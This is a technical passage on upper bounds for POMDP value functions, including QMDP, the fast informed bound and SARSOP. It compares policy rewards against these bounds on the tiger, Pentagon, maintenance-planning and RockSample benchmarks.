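The bound at belief b has the same form as before, with F in place of Q. In the QMDP formula, the agent sees the next state j before picking the next action u′, whereas in the FIB formula it knows only the old state i and the new observation y. A single choice for all j can never do better than a separate choice for each, so FIB is at least as tight as QMDP. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011; first published in 2000) proves this ordering and shows that computing FIB amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with |S||A||O| states.

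*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) introduces the tighter informed bound (TIB), which delays the information by two steps. Preparing TIB can take up to |A||O| times as much computation as preparing FIB.

In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, the bounds are:

| When the agent learns where the tiger is | Best plan | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
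| Immediately (visible state) | Open the prize door at every step | 200 |
| After the current action (QMDP) | Listen once, then open the prize door at every step | 189 |
| One step late (FIB) | Listen once before each opening | 87.2 |
| Two steps late (TIB) | Listen twice before each opening | 49.6 |
| Never (the actual problem) | Listen until one side leads by two | 19.4 |

Under the fast informed bound (FIB), the agent in the tiger problem receives a reward of −1 for listening, learns where the tiger was, and then opens the correct door. This yields a discounted reward of −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 every two steps, so the bound is 8.5/(1 − 0.95²) = 87.2. The tightest bound that Krale and colleagues computed for this problem is 40.5, still twice the true value.

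A point-based solver such as SARSOP tightens its upper bound as it runs, using the fact that the best value is a convex function of the belief. If a belief is a mixture of other beliefs, its value is at most the same mixture of their values, because an agent that knew which of those beliefs applied would have extra information. In the tiger problem, the best value is 28.4 when the agent knows where the tiger is and 19.4 when it thinks both doors are equally likely. A belief of 75 percent that the tiger is behind a particular door is an even mixture of the two, so its value is at most 23.9.

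These bounds are for discounted reward, but they also limit average reward, which can't exceed 1 − γ times the largest upper bound over all beliefs. For the tiger problem, the limit is 0.05 × 28.4 = 1.42 per step, and the controller with five memory states earns about 1.1.

A designer who has a simulator but no explicit model can estimate an upper bound by training an agent that sees the simulator's state. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) does this with Q-learning. The estimate is a true bound only if the training succeeds. If the agent learns badly, the estimate is too low, which makes the policy under test look better than it is.

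### What a gap means

A small gap between the measured reward and a valid upper bound proves that the policy is close to optimal, whatever method produced it. A large gap can mean either that the policy is poor or that the bound is loose. In the tiger problem, for example, even the optimal policy earns less than a tenth of the visible-state bound.

To learn more, the designer can tighten the bound or look for a better policy. Krale and colleagues ran SARSOP for an hour on several problems, starting it from either FIB or TIB. The gap is the difference between the upper bound and the value of the best policy found, as a share of that value's size:

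| Problem | States | Best policy found | Gap, starting from FIB | Gap, starting from TIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample (7×7 grid, 8 rocks) | 12,545 | 21.9 | 14% | 15% |
| Maintenance of three components | 64 | −2.63 | 18% | 10% |
| Pentagon, discounted | 212 | 0.35 | 12% | 8% |
| Hallway2 navigation | 92 | 0.36 | 156% | 135% |

The number of states is a poor predictor of the gap between the upper bound and the policy's reward. The maintenance problem has only 64 states, but it has 27 actions and 64 observations, compared with 13 actions and 3 observations in RockSample. In Hallway2, the upper bound is more than twice the reward of the best policy, and we cannot tell from these two values alone whether the policy is poor or the bound is loose.

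If a policy scores clearly above the upper bound, something is wrong. The simulator may use different rewards or a different discount from the model, or the program may contain a bug. If the model is inaccurate, the bound doesn't apply to performance in the real world.

### The Pentagon problem

Aberdeen and Baxter compared policies with different amounts of information on Pentagon, the navigation problem with 209 hidden states that they also used to time GAMP. A robot moves through corridors to a goal, declares that it has arrived, earns a reward of 1 and returns to the start. Its actions fail 12 percent of the time, and its observations are wrong 12 percent of the time. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* gives these average rewards, multiplied by 100, for ten runs of each method:

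| What the policy uses | Training method | Mean of ten runs | Best run | Steps per goal, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Gradient, visible state | 4.93 | 5.01 | 20 |
| Full belief | Variant of IState-GPOMDP | 2.67 | 3.65 | 27 |
| 20 memory states | GAMP | 2.89 | 3.00 | 33 |
| 5 memory states | IState-GPOMDP | 2.06 | 2.42 | 41 |
| 10 memory states | Exp-GPOMDP | 2.19 | 2.40 | 42 |
| Current observation only | IState-GPOMDP | 1.35 | 1.37 | 73 |

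Attributing each difference between the best runs to a single cause requires some care. On that reading, the drop from 5.01 to 3.65 would be due to the hidden state, the drop from 3.65 to 3.00 to limited memory, and the drop from 3.00 to about 2.4 to noisy gradients. The remaining difference of about 1 would be the benefit of having some memory rather than none.

Being unable to see the hidden state probably lowers performance by less than 1.36. The policy that used the full belief was trained by noisy gradient ascent, and three of its ten runs failed to reach even 2. It also scored each action by a single weighted sum of the belief's entries, while the optimal policy may need a more complicated rule. The paper therefore calls 3.65 only an "approximate upper bound" for policies with limited memory. The 5.01 figure is also a measured result rather than an exact optimum, although policy iteration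 could compute the optimum for 209 visible states in well under a second.

An older result also suggests that 3.65 is not the limit. Aberdeen and Baxter ran their best belief-based policy on the original, discounted version of the problem, where it earned 0.764. In his 1998 thesis, Anthony Cassandra had used value iteration and then chosen actions as if the most likely state were the true one. This method earned 0.791 when the robot knew where it started and 0.729 when it did not. Aberdeen and Baxter's robot always starts in the same place, so 0.791 is probably the fairer comparison. But they had trained their policy on a slightly different version of the task, so the 3 percent difference is only weak evidence that a better policy exists.

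The loss from limited memory is the least certain figure. The full belief leads on best runs, but GAMP has the higher mean, 2.89 against 2.67. The standard error of the belief-based mean is about 0.28, so this reversal could be chance. A policy with 20 memory states cannot be better than the best policy that uses the full belief. GAMP is more reliable because it has no sampling noise, but it can still stop at a local optimum. Its results also depended on which moves between memory states the random controller allowed. Training failed when more than three moves were allowed from each memory state, so GAMP's shortfall on best runs may partly reflect the difficulty of training the memory rather than its size.

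The comparison for gradient noise mixes controllers of different sizes. These are the best runs for controllers of the same size:

| Controller | GAMP | IState-GPOMDP | Exp-GPOMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 memory states, 2 moves from each | 2.70 | 2.42 | 2.33 |
| 20 memory states, 3 moves from each | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.36 |

Estimating the gradient from samples therefore loses about 0.3 with the small controller and more than 0.6 with the large one. Aberdeen and Baxter did not give IState-GPOMDP more steps per gradient estimate when they enlarged the controller, which may explain why the extra memory did not help. Part of the loss may also come from the bias that β introduces, which a longer run would not remove.

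The benefit of memory is the most reliable figure because the same algorithm produced both results. IState-GPOMDP's best result rises from 1.37 without memory to 2.42 with five memory states. The ten memoryless runs had a standard deviation of only 0.02, so their low reward is probably not due to bad luck in training, though all ten could have stopped at the same local optimum.

The choice of ceiling also affects how good a policy looks. GAMP's best policy covers 45 percent of the distance from the memoryless result to the visible-state result, but 71 percent of the distance to the belief-based result. A designer could replace this uncertain ceiling with a bound. For the discounted version with γ = 0.95, Krale and colleagues computed FIB in 4 seconds, and SARSOP produced a policy within about 8 percent of its upper bound in an hour. These bounds and the policy's value measure discounted reward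 from the start, so they cannot be subtracted from the average rewards in the ladder.

### Maintenance planning: SARSOP against nine learning algorithms

Bhustali and colleagues chose problems small enough for SARSOP to provide a strong reference. A system has four components, each undamaged, badly damaged or broken. At every step, the planner can repair, inspect or leave each component, and inspections sometimes give the wrong result. The system therefore has 81 joint states, 81 joint actions and 81 joint observations. The discount factor is 0.8, so costs more than about ten steps ahead matter little.

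SARSOP had the full model and ran for 48 hours on each problem without closing the gap between its bounds. The learning algorithms trained on 2.5 million to 20 million simulated steps per run. They also used the model, because their input was the belief about each component, which is computed from the model, rather than the raw inspection results. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether they could learn to remember past inspections.

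The table shows expected discounted costs, so lower is better, and an upper bound on reward becomes a lower bound on cost. The two learning columns give the best of ten runs for a joint actor-critic, which chooses all four actions together, and for a version of PPO with a separate agent for each component. The last column gives the cost of the best simple rule for when to inspect and repair.

| Components that must work | SARSOP's lower bound | SARSOP's policy | Joint actor-critic | PPO, one agent per component | Simple rule |
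|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 43.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 70.2 |
| 2 of 4 | 113.2 | 138.6 | 143.7 | 148.1 | 159.3 |
| 3 of 4 | 272.8 | 303.9 | 312.0 | 310.4 | 358.5 |
| 4 of 4 | 727.4 | 747.5 | 749.9 | 748.2 | 913.0 |

SARSOP's policy had the lowest cost of these methods on every problem, although the difference between it and PPO in the last row is within the measurement error. The joint actor-critic's cost was within 1 percent of SARSOP's when one working component was enough and within 4 percent in every case.

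However, the best of ten runs overstates how well the method typically performs. On the problem where one component is enough, four of the ten actor-critic runs ended at a cost of about 53.8. In the worst of them, the policy maintained only one component, while the best policies maintained two and let the other two fail.

The seven algorithms that choose each component's action separately did worse on average when the system had spare components. Their average excess cost over SARSOP rose from 0.3 percent when all four components had to work to 10.3 percent when one was enough. When every component is necessary, each agent can maintain its own component without coordinating with the others. Spare components require the agents to coordinate which ones to maintain, and gradient ascent can get stuck at a poor joint choice, as in the two-step example where both choices must match.

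Bhustali and colleagues call SARSOP's policies "(near-)optimal", but SARSOP's bounds don't prove this for every problem. The cost of SARSOP's policy exceeds the lower bound by 15, 22, 11 and 3 percent, from the top row to the bottom. If the true optimum is close to the lower bound, all the learned policies are further from optimal than they appear in the comparison with SARSOP. SARSOP may already be nearly optimal where the bound is loose, as in the tiger problem.

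When one working component is enough, PPO's policy costs 23 percent less than the simple rule but 7 percent more than SARSOP's policy. A comparison with the rule alone would not reveal that PPO's policy can be improved.

The largest system SARSOP could handle in these tests had four components. A system with ten would have 59,049 joint states and as many joint actions. According to Bhustali and colleagues, earlier studies trained policies for systems with up to 100 components but could compare them only with simple rules. For systems that large, a designer can solve a small version of the problem with a planner and check that the training program comes close to the same result. This tests the program but doesn't guarantee that the policy for the large system is equally good.

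### RockSample and other large benchmarks

In RockSample, a rover on a grid must collect valuable rocks and avoid worthless ones. It knows its position but has only an unreliable sensor to find out which rocks are valuable. The version with 3 rocks on a 5×5 grid has 201 states, and SARSOP solved it nearly optimally in about a second in Krale and colleagues' tests. On a 7×7 grid with 8 rocks, SARSOP found a policy worth 21.9 in an hour, with an upper bound of 25.0 on the optimal value. A designer who trains a policy on exactly this version can compare its value with 25.0 to see the most it could still improve.

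Gradient methods can do badly on RockSample because checking a rock only increases the reward if the agent then uses what it has learned, while driving straight to the exit gives a smaller but reliable reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Thai, 2018) compared seven policy-search methods on a variant of RockSample and on Pocman, a partly hidden version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. The best was a natural-gradient method that limits how quickly the policy loses its randomness, and this limit was essential for finding a good policy. However, ranking learning methods against each other doesn't show how close the best one is to optimal.

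*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) uses much larger versions of RockSample, with up to 20 rocks on a 20×20 grid. The largest has about 400 million states, far too many for a vector with one entry per state. The belief is still easy to store because the rocks are independent, so 20 probabilities are enough. The paper tests each trained policy network both on its own and with a search before every action. This comparison is a useful check for any trained policy when a simulator is available. If search greatly improves the reward, the network's own decisions leave room for improvement.

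A designer who has only a simulator can also use a planner. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* describes one that builds a finite-state controller from simulated runs. The planner's results came close to SARSOP's on small and moderate problems, even though only SARSOP had an explicit model.

### Planners that search for controllers

SARSOP has more difficulty when the discount is very close to 1. *Search and Explore* (2023) presents SAYNT, a program that searches for small finite-state controllers, guided by an analysis of beliefs. In a preliminary comparison, SARSOP did better on most problems with common discounts. When the discount was extremely close to 1 and the agent could reach many different beliefs, SARSOP typically failed to improve on its starting vectors, and SAYNT found better controllers. Both programs had the full model, so the difference comes from how they plan.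 This difference matters for average reward because approximating it with a discounted solver usually requires a discount close to 1.

When the state space is large, planners have to explore a very large set of beliefs or controllers. A recurrent network can instead learn similar responses to similar histories. This helps explain why the controllers that Hudák and colleagues extracted from trained networks outperformed those planners. Their method still requires the full model, both to run many fast simulations in parallel and to evaluate the extracted controller exactly.

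A designer can extract a finite-state controller from examples of the network's behaviour, either with an algorithm that learns a state machine or by training a second, simpler network to imitate the first. The exact evaluation applies only to the controller, so a designer who needs a guaranteed reward should deploy the controller rather than the network. If the controller earns less reward than the network did in simulation, the designer can extract a larger controller and evaluate that.
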